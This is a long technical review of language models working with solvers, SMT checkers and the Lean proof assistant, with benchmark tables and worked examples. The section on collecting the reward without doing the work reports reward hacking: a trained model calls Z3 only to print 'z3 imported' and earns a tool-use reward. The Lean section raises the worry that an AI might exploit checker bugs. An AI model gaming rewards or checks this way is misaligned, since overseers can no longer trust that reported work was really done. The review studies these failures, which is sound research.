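For each model, the slowest tenth of correct runs took roughly 70% of the solver time. In 56% of correct runs, waiting for the language model to write the program took longer than building and solving the problem, so a better formulation would have saved little time in those runs.

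The study also measured silent errors. Gurobi reported "OPTIMAL" for 4,602 programs, and 338 of them (7%) had the wrong value.

### Models that write their own search

One possible remedy for the slow cases is to ask the language model to make its programs faster. Wang and colleagues tested this on their 100 combinatorial problems, using 4,577 instances of different sizes. The models wrote a search in plain Python, called OR-Tools from Python, or stated the problem in MiniZinc, which passed it to the same OR-Tools solver. The first three numeric columns show the share of all instances solved correctly within 256 seconds. The last two show the share of returned answers that were correct.

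| Model | Python search | OR-Tools from Python | MiniZinc | Returned answers correct, Python search | Returned answers correct, MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 60.9% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% | 70.2% | 52.2% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% | 71.6% | 54.4% | 85.6% | 92.5% |

Calling the solver from Python improved the models' results by 7 to 15 points, but two of the three models did worse with MiniZinc than with their own search. The solver was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how well the models could write Python and MiniZinc code for it. MiniZinc's answer was more reliable when it produced one, which matters if a wrong plan is worse than no plan.

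When Wang and colleagues also asked for efficient programs, the median speed-up was only 3% to 12%, and many instances became slower. DeepSeek-V3.2's score with OR-Tools fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. Some programs replaced a full search with a local one, and others added unchecked limits. In the factory problem, a model might add "*x* ≤ 1" to narrow the search. The solver would then prove that 9 is the best result, although the right answer is 10.

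This appears to conflict with *FrontierOR*, where the stronger models often wrote their own methods, but a standard formulation often used up the full hour on those tasks, so a model had more to gain from a faster method. The large improvements there also came from testing each program and keeping the better ones, while Wang and colleagues did not show the models whether their answers were correct. It therefore seems best to have the model state the problem plainly when the solver can finish, and to let it design a search, with a way to test the result, only when the solver can't.

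### Moving to another solver

Companies change solvers because of licences, speed or the types of problem each can handle, and they then need new code for the same algebra. Guan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to write optimisation models. They trained one with ORLM's method, using complete worked solutions written for Gurobi. They trained the other, called OMSO, on only 3,000 problems and their final answers, and rewarded it when its own Gurobi program ran and returned the right value.

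With Gurobi, the ORLM copy and OMSO did about equally well on NL4Opt, at 84.9% and 84.1%. When Guan and colleagues asked for OR-Tools instead, without further training, the ORLM copy fell to 4.9% and OMSO to 77.6%. The original model scored 59.2% with OR-Tools, so training on worked solutions had made it worse for anyone who needed to switch solvers.

The original model scored zero on every benchmark with COPT, a solver that is rare in training data. A hundred translated examples raised its score on NL4Opt to 81.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 85.3%. Learning a new solver's syntax evidently takes few examples, but learning to read constraints is harder. In a hand-checked sample of 516 problems, OMSO's training cut errors in the variables from 6.6% to 0.8%, but errors in the constraints only from 18.0% to 16.1%.

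### Finding modelling errors with an SMT solver

If the mistakes are in the constraints, a system needs a way to find them without access to the right answer. A language model usually writes a problem out twice, first as algebra and then as code, and *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an SMT solver to test whether the two versions describe the same problem.

Suppose the algebra for the factory includes "*x* ≤ 2" but the code leaves it out. The method works as follows:

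1. The SMT solver looks for a plan that the code allows and the algebra forbids. It might return *x* = 3 and *y* = 0, which shows that the code is missing a constraint.
2. It looks for a plan that the algebra allows and the code forbids. Here there is none.
3. Once both versions allow the same plans, it looks for two plans that their objectives rank differently. If the code maximised 2*x* + 3*y* by mistake, it would prefer two tonnes of the second product to two of the first, while the algebra would prefer the reverse.
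4. An ordinary program rebuilds the code from the algebra, or a language model revises it with the counterexample as a guide. The SMT solver repeats the tests before the system accepts the repair.

If the SMT solver finds no counterexample in the first three steps, the two versions match even if they look different. This is a stronger test than comparing final values because it would catch a missing "*y* ≥ 0", even though the factory's answer is still 10 without it.

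Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 3,034 problems with six Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The share of outputs whose algebra and code matched rose from 43.2% to 88.2%, mostly because the system could supply code where the model's own was missing or broken. The share of correct answers rose only from 27.1% to 40.2%, so after repair nearly half of all outputs had matching algebra and code but a wrong answer.

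A model that misses a limit while reading the problem will leave it out of both versions, so comparing them won't reveal the omission. *ORSMT* can also test a plan against requirements from the original text, but those requirements first have to be translated into logic, which is the same translation problem.

The benefit is also smaller for better systems. Adding *ORSMT* to a later version of OptiMUS raised its correct answers from 21.3% to 39.5%, but the stronger OptiMind improved only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The checker handles only linear problems, and within ten seconds it produced a result for only 4 of the 14 problems with at least 1,000 constraints, which are the ones most like industrial work.

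### How much of the logic-grid gain remains

The benefit of handing the search to a solver carries over well to optimisation. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 78 points on the hardest tour problems and 100 on the hardest network-flow problems, compared with 66.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B on logic grids. These are also the optimisation problems most like logic grids, because a program generated them from templates and their rules are familiar.

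Accurate translation carries over much less. The gain from adding a solver is *f* − *s*, where *f* is the share of problems the model formalises correctly and *s* is its score alone. On large industrial problems *s* falls towards zero, so the gain is about equal to *f*, and it can't exceed the score with a solver however low *s* is. For GPT-5.1 on MIPLIB-NL, *f* was at most about 39%, allowing for a few timeouts.

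A system also can't expose a missing constraint by looking for a second solution, as it could on logic grids. The missing constraint makes the best plan look better, so someone who knows the factory has to notice that it can't make 4 tonnes of the first product.

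## Mathematics

A timetable or a factory plan has a fixed size, so a solver can in principle finish the search. Mathematicians usually want results that hold for every size, and no solver can try them all. Language models still made major progress in mathematics in 2026, mostly by solving problems themselves and using tools to calculate or check.

### Calculating, deciding and checking

A tool can do three jobs in mathematics, and the seating puzzle can illustrate all of them. Suppose *n* people sit in *n* chairs and, as before, Ann is somewhere to the left of Bob and Cy is not in chair 1.

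The first job is to calculate. To count the seatings for eight people, a model can write a few lines of Python:

```
from itertools import permutations
people = ["Ann", "Bob", "Cy", "Di", "Ed", "Flo", "Gus", "Hal"]
count = 0
for row in permutations(people):
    if row.index("Ann") < row.index("Bob") and row[0] != "Cy":
        count += 1
print(count)
```

The program goes through all 40,320 orders and prints 17,640. The model chose the method, and Python carried it out.

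A tool can also decide a question within a restricted theory, so the model doesn't need its own method for solving it. For example, to find out whether Ann can sit in chair 8, the model writes the clues as constraints, adds *a* = 8, where *a* is Ann's chair, and runs an SMT solver. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means she can't.

Finally, a tool can check a proof. If someone proposes that a formula gives the number of seatings for every *n*, a person or a model has to find a proof, and a proof assistant such as Lean then checks each step.

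| Job | What the model writes | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating | A method | Carries out the steps |
| Deciding | A formal statement of the question | Finds the answer |
| Checking | A formal statement and a proof | Accepts the proof or points to a step that fails |

Only deciding resembles the approach that worked on logic grids, because only there does the model hand over the whole search.

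### A formula for every number of chairs

With three chairs a solver finds 2 seatings, and with four it finds 9. If it has to exclude each seating before looking for the next, 20 people would take more than 10^18 rounds. A formula gives the count at once for any *n* from 3 upwards:

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 1)!/2

The proof takes three steps:

1. The *n* people can fill the chairs in *n*! ways. Swapping Ann and Bob turns every seating with Ann on the left into one with Bob on the left, and the reverse, so exactly half of the seatings, *n*!/2, have Ann to the left of Bob.
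2. Some of these put Cy in chair 1. The other *n* − 1 people can then fill the remaining chairs in (*n* − 1)! ways, and the same swap shows that half of those, (*n* − 1)!/2, have Ann to the left of Bob.
3. Subtracting the second number from the first, and using *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1)!, gives *n*!/2 − (*n* − 1)!/2 = (*n* − 1)(*n* − 1)!/2.

The formula matches the counts of 2, 9 and 17,640, but no amount of counting could prove that it always holds. The expression *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, so a program that checked only those values would find no exception. For *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The proof of the seating formula depends on swapping Ann and Bob, an idea that does not appear in the clues.

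### What a solver can decide

A more powerful solver would not remove this difficulty. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that some mathematical questions have no general method of solution. A version of Turing's argument shows that no procedure can settle every statement about whole numbers that uses addition, multiplication, "not", "and", "every" and "some".

1. Such a statement can express that a particular program eventually stops. A single huge number can encode the complete record of a run, so the statement is that some number encodes a run that ends.
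2. The procedure could therefore tell us whether any given program stops when its input is its own text.
3. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which reads another program's text, applies the procedure and does the opposite. It runs for ever if the other program would stop on its own text, and stops if the other would run for ever.
4. When the contrary program reads its own text, it stops exactly if it doesn't stop. That is impossible, so the procedure can't exist.

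This rules out a single method that works for all statements, but any particular statement may still have a proof. Some restricted theories are also decidable, such as Presburger arithmetic, which allows whole numbers to be added and compared but has no products of variables. It can express that every whole number is either *y* + *y* or *y* + *y* + 1 for some *y*. The theory of the real numbers is decidable even with multiplication. But if whole-number variables can be multiplied together, no procedure can decide for every equation whether it has a solution.

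Logic grids are well within what is decidable. The seating formula does not fit any of these restricted theories, because it contains a factorial and covers every *n*.

Mathematicians often use induction to prove statements about all whole numbers. They prove the statement for zero, then prove that if it holds for some number *k* it also holds for *k* + 1. The SMT solver cvc5 can set up these two cases by itself, but it often lacks the helper statements, or lemmas, needed to prove them, for example when the statement is *x* × *y* = *y* × *x*. Feng and colleagues had a language model suggest the lemmas.

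Many of the lemmas a model suggests are either false, as *x* + 0 = 0 would be, or true but unhelpful. False lemmas are dangerous because they contradict the definitions, and a solver can prove anything from a contradiction. The system therefore uses the solver first to test whether the goal follows with the suggested lemmas as premises, and then to try to prove each lemma from the original definitions. If it cannot prove a lemma, it prompts the model for further lemmas, up to three levels deep.

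On 706 problems, the combination of model and solver proved around 25% more than leading solvers did alone. This figure measures how much a model adds to a solver, whereas the gains on logic grids measure how much a solver adds to a model. The approach is still the closest in mathematics to the logic-grid method, because the solver does most of the detailed reasoning and the model supplies the missing ideas.

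### Running code on competition problems

In 2022 researchers introduced program-aided language models, which write a program for a word problem and leave the arithmetic to an interpreter. To find how many rolls are left when a bakery bakes 23 trays of 18 and sells 367, the model writes `23 * 18 - 367`, and Python returns 47. Models at the time often set up such problems correctly but got the multiplication wrong, so running Python improved their scores on school arithmetic.

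Code also lets models do calculations that would be impractically long in prose. Lin and Xu observed models also using it to explore problems and test guesses, as a mathematician might try the seating formula on small cases before looking for a proof.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, December 2025) reports scores with and without tools for NVIDIA's own model and for GPT-OSS-20B on three tests: AIME, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions in many subjects.

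| Test | Nemotron, no tools | Nemotron, with tools | GPT-OSS-20B, no tools | GPT-OSS-20B, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.1% | 99.2% | 91.7% | 98.7% |
| GPQA | 73.0% | 75.0% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.6% | 15.5% | 10.9% | 17.3% |

Tools removed 92% of Nemotron's errors on AIME and 84% of GPT-OSS-20B's, but less than 10% of either model's errors on the other two tests. This is probably because a short program can often find or confirm an AIME answer by trying cases, but can't supply a missing fact about chemistry. A high AIME score with code is therefore weak evidence of a similar gain elsewhere, even within mathematics, where many questions don't have numerical answers.

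The competition itself also leaves little room for improvement. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports AIME 2026 scores of 97.1%, 97.7% and 99.2% for three open models. It labels its Humanity's Last Exam results as obtained without tools but does not label its AIME results this way, so code may have contributed to the AIME scores. If it didn't, adding code could now raise them by at most three points.

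### How Lean checks a proof

Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A theorem in Lean has two parts, a statement and a proof. This one states that 0 + *n* = *n* for every whole number *n*:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
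```

The equation 0 + *n* = *n* needs a proof because Lean's definition of addition makes *n* + 0 equal to *n* immediately, but not 0 + *n*. The proof uses induction. For zero, both sides are equal by definition, so the command `rfl` is enough. For *k* + 1, the name `ih` stands for the assumption that 0 + *k* = *k*. The last line regroups 0 + (*k* + 1) as (0 + *k*) + 1 and uses `ih` to replace 0 + *k* with *k*.

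Suppose a model omits `ih` at the end. Lean rejects the proof with the message "unsolved goals", followed by the available assumption, 0 + *k* = *k*, and the equation still to be proved, (0 + *k*) + 1 = *k* + 1. The model can use this to identify the missing step, revise the proof and run it again.

In the solver systems, error messages helped mainly with code that failed to run, and models sometimes approved wrong answers. With Lean, the model can keep revising a proof until Lean accepts it. The statement is then proved, though it may not be the statement the user had in mind.

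Commands like `rw` construct a proof. The kernel, a small program, then checks every step of the proof against the rules of Lean's logic (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). A bug in a command therefore does little harm, since the kernel should reject any faulty proof that results. Proofs can also use theorems already proved in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems by more than 700 contributors, according to Hales.

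Writing proofs for Lean is a different skill from finding answers. On miniF2F, a set of problems that people have already stated formally, Nemotron 3 Nano proved 50.0% of problems on its first attempt. GPT-OSS-20B proved 12.1% and Qwen3-30B 5.7%, although all three models scored at least 85% on AIME 2025 without tools.

With 32 attempts per problem, the three scores rose to 79.9%, 43.0% and 16.8%. These higher scores are useful in practice because Lean identifies the attempt that works. If a model writes 32 proofs in prose, someone still has to check which, if any, are right.

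The earlier formula for solver gain, *f* − *s*, assumed that the solver always finishes once it has a correct formalisation. A proof assistant doesn't find the proof, so another factor matters. If *f* is the share of problems that the model states correctly, and *p* is the share of those for which it finds a proof that passes, then

share of problems solved = *f* × *p*

On logic grids, the chance of solving a correctly formalised problem (*p*) is close to 1 as long as the solver doesn't run out of time, so the result depends on the chance that the model formalises the problem correctly (*f*). In miniF2F, people have already written the formal statements, so the score measures *p*.

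That share has risen quickly. Hales, who led the proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, writes that its formal version took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI had written in 11 days and 13 million lines. In this case and many others, mathematicians had already found the proof, and the model had to translate it and fill in the details. This process is called autoformalisation. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can now use to verify a paper.

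### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a model helped to find a proof that nobody had known. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers *s* with a real part above 1, it is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

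Computers had already found more than ten trillion of these zeros, all with a real part of ½. Such a search could not prove the hypothesis, only refute it by finding an exception.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model, Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

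Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of working with Claude. Alpöge had the two of them try to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified, "toy" setting, then guided them to the right analogue of that setting for the real problem. Alpöge says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, for a sum of length *X* over prime powers, Claude suggested repeating a construction called a theta lift √*X* times, a number Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge and Claude then formalised the whole argument.

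Marcus (2026) concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Both readings of Alpöge's note are plausible, but nobody has tried the experiment without Alpöge, so it is unclear how much of the guidance was essential.

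Lean made the proof believable. The broad outline in Alpöge's note made no sense to experts, and one told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
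2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted every step. They worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second kernel verified the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. Lean lets an author leave a placeholder for a missing step or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, but either would appear in a list of the axioms behind the results. Rubinstein's list contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

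Independent checkers matter more than they used to. Breitner writes that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel, and that people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless asked to. In response, Breitner built con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. It comes with a proof, relative to standard set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

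On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same statements, and six kernels accepted it. The first proof was therefore long mostly because of how the model wrote it.

Lean can establish that a theorem is true without giving anyone a reason they can follow, and people are still some way from understanding this argument. Rubinstein's guide to it, written with the help of AI, had reached 265 pages by November 22. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements in classical terms, but does not yet prove any of them outright.

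### Proving the wrong theorem

Alpöge and Claude did not have to translate the Riemann hypothesis into a formal statement for their proof, an advantage most AI-written proofs lack. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that people had stated the hypothesis formally well before anyone had a proof. When a model writes both the statement and the proof, the statement may not match the intended theorem, and Lean can still accept the proof.

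Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but this version states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for any *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* in ℕ, Lean's type of whole numbers, with *n* at least 3. The code compiles and looks right, but ℕ includes zero in Lean. The statement is false because both sides are zero when *a*, *b* and *c* are zero and *n* = 3.

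A false statement like this one is fairly safe, because Lean will reject any attempted proof. Writing a statement that is too weak is a more serious mistake. If a model required *n* to be at least 3 and also at most 2, no number would qualify, so the theorem would hold trivially and Lean would accept a one-line proof. Checking the proof more carefully would not expose the mistake.

When Mathlib already contains the statement, a program can compare the new formal version with it, as in the Riemann case. Otherwise an expert has to read the new version. That is easy for two lines of code, but a statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

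The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on around 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully, and considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for a classification, since leaving a group out of the list or defining it wrongly would probably make the theorem false. But a proof could still exist if a definition made the theorem trivial.

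It is hard to measure how accurately models now translate statements. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so the 13% reflects incomplete work more than bad translation. The other 87% are not known to be right, because nobody had tested them all systematically by mid-November.

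*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found that language models still raised too many false alarms to replace an expert reader. Errors in definitions can also spread to later work that uses those definitions. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Whether this supports the solver approach

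Marcus is right that the Riemann proof relied heavily on Lean, but his description of Lean as a "symbolic AI solving system" fits Z3 much better. Claude and Alpöge, not Lean, came up with the ideas and overall structure of the proof. Lean does work like a solver in small steps, where its commands can automatically settle questions such as simple inequalities between whole numbers.

Models can also search for proofs without Lean. More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came with no Lean code, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) trained one version of its model on proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, along with a model's written checks of those proofs. Written checks don't provide the same certainty as Lean. Three papers have since been removed from OpenAI's release because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

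The success in mathematics is therefore the best evidence so far for the view that stronger models will take over the search and leave the checking to a formal tool. It gives little support to the idea that a model should only state the problem. The method used for logic-grid puzzles carries over to questions in decidable theories and, when a model suggests lemmas, to some proofs by induction, but these are a small part of mathematics. On competition problems with numerical answers, most of the benefit comes from running ordinary code.

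Solver systems and proof assistants both depend on the formal statement being correct, and mathematics has an advantage here that would be hard to copy in other fields. Thousands of people care about the Riemann hypothesis, its statement is short once Mathlib has defined the zeta function, and experts needed to check it only once. A school's timetable needs a new formal statement every year because its constraints change, and probably no person will ever read that statement.

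## Whether skill trained with tools on one kind of problem helps on another

Designers cannot prepare a prompt for every problem that users might bring, such as a new timetable. Training could help if a model that learns to use a solver on one kind of problem also improves on kinds it has never practised. Lin and Xu's theorem about what a model can achieve with a tool does not settle whether this happens, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In most experiments, models improved on unfamiliar problems, but it is often hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better use of the tool.

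### How a reward teaches tool use

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same problem. During an attempt it can write some code, and a program runs the code and adds the output to the model's text. At the end, a checker compares the final answer with the known one and assigns a reward *R*. A common method then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (*R* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

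Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including its tool calls, so nobody has to label which calls were useful.

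If all eight attempts fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Researchers therefore often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples until it sometimes succeeds.

Another weakness is that a correct answer gets the same reward even if it was reached by luck. In the training that Guan and colleagues used for optimisation, for example, a factory model without the constraint *y* ≥ 0 would have received the full reward for its answer.

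### SAT-RL

In October 2026 Sun and Meel used reinforcement learning to teach two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to work with solvers. They first trained the models to imitate 1,260 synthetic examples, each pairing a problem in words with a working solver program. They made the problems by filling in templates with random values, covering 16 types such as colouring a graph or placing queens on a chessboard. The task in each example was to decide whether a solution exists, find one, or count them all.

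The models then practised on 1,575 puzzles from SAT-Bench. A program makes each puzzle from a random logical formula, and a language model turns the parts of the formula into English conditions. The question is always whether all the conditions can hold together. For each puzzle, Sun and Meel picked one of five Python packages at random (Z3, PySMT, PySAT, OR-Tools or SymPy) and instructed the model to use it. The reward was the sum of four parts:

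| What the checker looks at | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format of the final answer | 0.1 if a program can read it |
| Final answer | 1 if right, 0 for "I don't know", slightly below −1 if wrong |
| Last solver call | 0.1 if it runs and uses the assigned package |
| Formula in that call | 1 if equivalent to the true formula |

A model that guesses "yes" or "no" at random loses slightly on average, so it does better to admit that it doesn't know.

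The reward for the formula targets silent translation errors. As in *FOL-Proof*, Z3 looks for a situation in which the model's formula and the true one disagree, and the two are equivalent if there is none. One puzzle was about experiments by three scientists. Writing *A*, *B* and *C* for the successes of Anna, Ben and Clara, its four conditions were:

*C* or not *A*
*C* or not *B*
not *C* or not *B*
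*C* or *B*

The model's program left out the first condition and still earned the full reward. The second and third conditions together rule out *B*, so the fourth requires *C*, which makes the first true whether or not *A* is true. This check is possible only because every SAT-Bench puzzle comes with its true formula, which a real timetable would not have.

Sun and Meel tested the larger model on new SAT-Bench puzzles, on AIME 2025 and on Enigmata, a collection of 36 types of puzzle. They compared SAT-RL with their own version of ReTool, a 2025 method for training models to mix reasoning with code. They also trained their ReTool model on SAT-Bench, but let it write any code and gave it no reward for the formula.

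| Qwen3.5-9B | SAT-Bench | Enigmata | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.1% | 33.9% | 86.7% |
| ReTool | 83.5% | 47.9% | – |
| SAT-RL | 97.2% | 59.9% | 88.3% |

With SAT-RL, the small model scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the kind of puzzle it was trained on (97.2% against 93.0%), but lower on Enigmata (59.9% against 72.5%).

### How much of the gain is solver skill

The 83-point rise on SAT-Bench greatly overstates what the model learned about logic. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would score about 50%, but the untrained model scored 14.1% because a program could read fewer than 20% of its answers. More than 70% of the readable answers must have been right, which is about what the model scored after imitating the worked examples (70.0%). The readable answers may have come from easier puzzles, but formatting accounts for a large part of the gain.

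It may have helped on Enigmata too, where the prompt asked for the same answer format. Sun and Meel also do not say whether the untrained models could run code, so the 26-point gain on Enigmata could come from a mix of readable answers, access to tools and real skill.

The ReTool version is a better comparison, because that model also learned the format and could use tools. It gained 14 points on Enigmata, more than half of SAT-RL's 26. The remaining 12 points are the best estimate of what the solver training added, but they varied a lot between categories:

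| Enigmata category | Puzzles | Before training | ReTool | SAT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 539 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 53.4% |
| Sequential | 402 | 18.4% | 22.9% | 46.0% |
| Search | 320 | 23.8% | 41.6% | 45.6% |
| Graph | 220 | 37.3% | 55.9% | 59.5% |
| Logic | 180 | 45.0% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| Arithmetic | 120 | 70.0% | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| Cryptography | 120 | 15.0% | 77.5% | 100.0% |

The logic category consists of FOLIO questions, logic grids and puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. These are the closest to the problems that solver systems usually handle, but the solver training added nothing to what general tool training had achieved on them.

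On grid puzzles, the ReTool version scored four points lower than the untrained model. That drop is small enough to be chance, but general tool training evidently didn't help there. SAT-RL did help, but a third of Enigmata's grid category consists of sudokus and magic squares, which also appeared in SAT-RL's worked examples. Sun and Meel give no separate scores for these puzzles. SAT-RL still leads ReTool by about 11 points when the whole grid category is left out.

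Much of that lead comes from the sequential puzzles, such as sliding numbered tiles into order. Neither stage of training included anything like them, so the lead on these puzzles is the study's strongest evidence that skill with solvers transferred. But the Enigmata scores come from one attempt per puzzle by a single trained model of each kind, chosen from three for its SAT-Bench score. Another training run might give a different lead.

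The AIME results show almost no transfer to mathematics. After training, the model gave 212 right answers in 240 attempts, compared with 208 before, and it solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once both times. Its high score before training left little room to improve, so a harder test might have shown more transfer.

### Collecting the reward without doing the work

Sun and Meel also trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B with one part of the method removed, and measured how often the answers were right and how often the formulas were equivalent to the true ones.

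| Training | Right answers | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAT-RL | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| No worked examples | 54.9% | 48.1% |
| No assigned solver | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| No reward for the formula | 91.2% | 80.6% |

Without the worked examples, the model did little better than guessing. It also did much worse than the ReTool version, for which Sun and Meel mention no such examples. Requiring a model to use an unfamiliar package may be worse than letting it write any code.

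Without the reward for the formula, the model's solver call in some attempts only loaded Z3 and printed "z3 imported". The call ran without errors and used the right package, so it earned the 0.1 for tool use, but the model found its answer some other way. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the designers wanted. Roughly one answer in ten was right even though the formula was wrong or missing.

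When the model could choose its solver, it used Z3 in more than 99% of its calls. It scored 52.7% on Enigmata, compared with 59.9% when solvers were assigned at random, but random assignment made almost no difference on SAT-Bench. Practice with several solvers therefore seems to matter mainly for new problems, where Z3 may not be the best choice.

Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, found a subtler version of the empty call. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic and rewarded it mainly for right answers. Their most accurate set-up scored 89.9%, but only 1.6% of its programs contained any real logical structure. The model reasoned in prose and used Prolog only for the final calculation.

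Rewards and prompts that required structure fixed this. Mellgren and colleagues conclude that requiring structure must lower accuracy, but their results suggest the loss can be small. One set-up produced structured programs 91.5% of the time and scored 87.7%, but it could retry up to 20 times when a program returned no number. With a single try, it scored 72.0%.

Reward hacking makes transfer hard to judge from scores alone. A model trained to use Prolog may improve on a new subject only because it has become better at reasoning in prose. Mellgren and colleagues tested their model on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and law, but they acknowledge that the test mainly measured whether the model could write valid Prolog to output the number of the option it had chosen.

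### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on mathematics with a Python interpreter, then tested them on other kinds of problems. The reward depended only on the answer and the format of the tool calls. Besides GPQA, they used TheoremQA, whose questions require applying a theorem, and WebInstruct, which includes physics, biology, business and philosophy.

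| Model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no tools | 32.4% | 41.4% | 60.4% |
| 7B, tools but no tool training | 28.5% | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| 7B, trained with tools | 35.6% | 50.3% | 73.6% |
| 32B, no tools | 38.6% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| 32B, tools but no tool training | 35.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% |
| 32B, trained with tools | 46.4% | 57.4% | 82.3% |

Giving the models Python without training them to use it lowered every score. After training on mathematics alone, every score was 3 to 14 points higher than without tools. Chen and colleagues report accuracies of 79% to 82% in business, physics, biology and philosophy, and conclude that the models learned ways of using tools that don't depend on the subject.

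One of their examples is a chemistry problem about a gas, NOCl, that breaks down into NO and chlorine. The task is to find the pressure of NO at equilibrium, when the pressures must satisfy

*P*(NO)² × *P*(Cl₂) / *P*(NOCl)² = 0.060

The model calculated a value for each pressure, then used Python to check the values by substituting them into the equation. The chemistry is new, but a model can easily learn from algebra to check solutions this way.

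The experiment did not include a model given the same reinforcement learning on mathematics without tools, so practice in careful reasoning might by itself have raised the other scores, especially in philosophy, where it is hard to see what Python would add. The models without tool training had also already been tuned to follow instructions, while the tool-trained ones started from base models.

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (May 2026) separates these effects better, at least within mathematics. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 reasoning models to use Python. They tested each model on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, with and without tools, before and after training.

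| Model | No tools | With tools | Effect of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 54.3% | 50.3% | −4.0 |
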